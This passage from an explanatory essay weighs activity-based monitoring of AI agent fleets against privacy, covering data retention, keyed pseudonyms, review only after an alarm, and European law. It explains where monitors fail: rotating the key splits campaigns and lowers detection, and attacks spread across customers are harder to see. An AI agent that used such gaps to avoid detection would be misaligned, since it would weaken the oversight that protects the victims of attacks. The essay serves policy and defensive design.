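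By then Anthropic had changed its approach too. On 1 September, after customers objected, it announced a system that lets them keep the records in their own cloud storage, as PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of this activity and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them.

Both schemes move the stored data instead of getting rid of them, so someone still has a history of what each agent did. Moving the data does help a bank or hospital, which already holds the same information and has staff with permission to read it.

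The schemes may also weaken monitoring in some cases. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen credentials as one reason for monitoring, and a company in that position will want the warning. But if the customer is the attacker, the warning goes to the attacker. OpenAI avoids this by receiving a limited signal itself, which it can use to suspend a customer. Both schemes have more trouble detecting campaigns that span several customers, because each customer's records are kept separate. Anthropic says its monitoring works across time and accounts, but has not said how long a period it covers or whether it can compare activity held by different customers.

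Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that, when OpenAI announced its system, nobody else could check the claim that software traced patterns while no employee could read them. One way to support such a claim is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data in protected memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. Customers can then use remote attestation to verify which program is running. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses these tools and lists remaining difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, a customer who appeals against a suspension may have to reveal the content the system was protecting.

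Records of agents can last much longer than 30 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, an activity feed that business customers can retrieve for compliance goes back six years. Transcripts of agent sessions on employees' own computers also go back six years, unless the organisation sets a different period or has zero retention. An employer may hold a far longer history of a worker's agents than the AI company uses to look for attacks.

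### Pseudonyms

An operator can also keep the records but replace each account number with a keyed pseudonym, made by combining the number with a secret key and hashing the result. If the numbers were hashed without a key, anyone could hash every possible number and look for matches. The same account always gets the same pseudonym, so baselines and coordination graphs work as before. Only the holder of the key can find out whose account it is.

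Replacing names with random letters protects users from an analyst who is merely curious. It does little against someone with outside knowledge, because knowing four places and times is enough to single out most people in the records.

Operators can limit that risk by changing the key regularly, say every month, so that no pseudonym has a long history. But this also splits long campaigns. In the earlier example, an operator who added up the scores of 100 linked transcripts caught 75% of campaigns. If the key changes halfway through, the operator has two groups of 50 and can't tell that they belong together. Testing each group at a false positive rate of 0.5% catches 54% of campaigns. A trusted custodian who kept the old key could reconnect the halves, but could also rebuild the long histories that changing the key was meant to prevent.

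### Access only after an alarm

Many operators have software read everything and people read only what it flags. Under Anthropic's policy for its most capable models, no employee can read a stored conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

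The privacy this preserves depends on how many false alarms there are and how many transcripts each one lets reviewers read. In the earlier fleet of 20,000 accounts, judging whole accounts instead of transcripts cut false alarms from about 1,000 a day to 20. But if reviewers may then read everything a flagged account did in the past 30 days, at 50 transcripts a day, those 20 alarms give them access to up to 30,000 transcripts. An operator can reduce that number by first releasing only the transcripts that contributed to the alarm, then releasing more only if those look suspicious.

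Monitoring may also wrongly flag unusually personal material. Tamkin and colleagues looked for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers and found that one group of wrongly flagged conversations came from people who wanted help with their CVs. They suggest that the classifiers reacted to the amount of personal information, which can look like an attempt to track somebody.

Letting people read only what the monitor flags also weakens detection, because nobody finds out what the monitor misses. An operator could let reviewers read a small random sample of unflagged transcripts, but that means reading the work of users whom nobody suspects of anything. Tests with synthetic attacks can partly replace this sampling.

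### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including metadata. *Semantic alignment of the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive metadata model* gives the example of a 24-year-old man who belongs to a minority group and has breast cancer, and who could be identified from those details without his name.

European data protection authorities have judged whether data are anonymous by asking whether someone could single out a person, link records about them, or infer something about them. Activity-based monitoring is designed to do all three, so a log that is good enough for monitoring will rarely count as anonymous if it concerns people's agents. Pseudonymous records remain personal data for whoever holds the key. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that they are not necessarily personal data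 for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone, which could help companies that receive only limited signals.

The GDPR permits monitoring but requires a legal basis for it. A company will often rely on its legitimate interest in security, which it must weigh against users' rights. It may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Using safety logs to choose advertisements or rank employees would normally need a separate justification. Data about health, religion and political views has stronger protection, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can extend to data from which such facts can be deduced. People also have rights when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, which is a reason to have a person confirm a ban.

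The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The high-risk category includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest. A monitor used only to detect security breaches by agents might fall outside the category, but probably not if managers also used its results to judge the people behind the agents.

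Other workplace rules also apply. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man whose employer dismissed him after reading private messages he had sent from a work account. It found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer had warned him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. In Germany, a works council has a say in any technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An employer that installs agents and logs everything they do may have installed such a system without realising it.

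### Whose agents are they?

One reason to monitor fleets of agents is to protect privacy. Attackers can use agents to steal customer lists, source code and passwords from people who never agreed to let a stranger's agent read them. If an attack is split among several accounts and can be detected only by comparing their activity, a company that deletes every record immediately puts its own customers' privacy ahead of the victims'. Stored records can also clear an innocent customer whose credentials someone else used.

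The civil-liberties objection is that a company's records of everyone remain dangerous after the reason for keeping them has passed, because courts, police and employers can ask for them. In 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. Comparing users with a baseline also draws attention to people whose work or lives are unusual, such as security researchers, and users who know this may avoid asking legitimate questions. There is still little evidence that activity-based monitoring catches much more than per-transcript monitoring, which makes it harder to justify watching millions of people this way.

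How these arguments balance depends a great deal on the fleet.

| Fleet | Whose lives the records describe | Suitable limits |
|---|---|---|
| A company's agents in training and tests | Almost nobody's, except outsiders whose data the agents obtain | Detailed logs, kept for months or years |
| Agents that a company's staff use | Employees, and customers whose files they handle | Advance notice, and no use of the logs to judge performance |
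| Business customers' agents | The customer's staff, clients or patients | Storage and review by the customer, with limited signals to the AI company |
| Consumers' agents | The users, their families and their contacts | Short retention, pseudonyms and access only after an alarm |

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were taking a test and had no users, so OpenAI could have recorded every message and file for a year with little effect on anyone's privacy. Companies can therefore build and test activity-based monitoring on their own agents, and measure what it adds, before they extend it to customers.

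For consumers' agents, the strongest privacy safeguards also make a small or slow campaign hardest to find. Operators could start with records that reveal little, such as counts of accounts that contact the same unusual server, and look more closely only if they find something suspicious. They would miss some campaigns this way, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage those campaigns could do. A company may reasonably keep more data about requests for dangerous biological work than about agents that book holidays.
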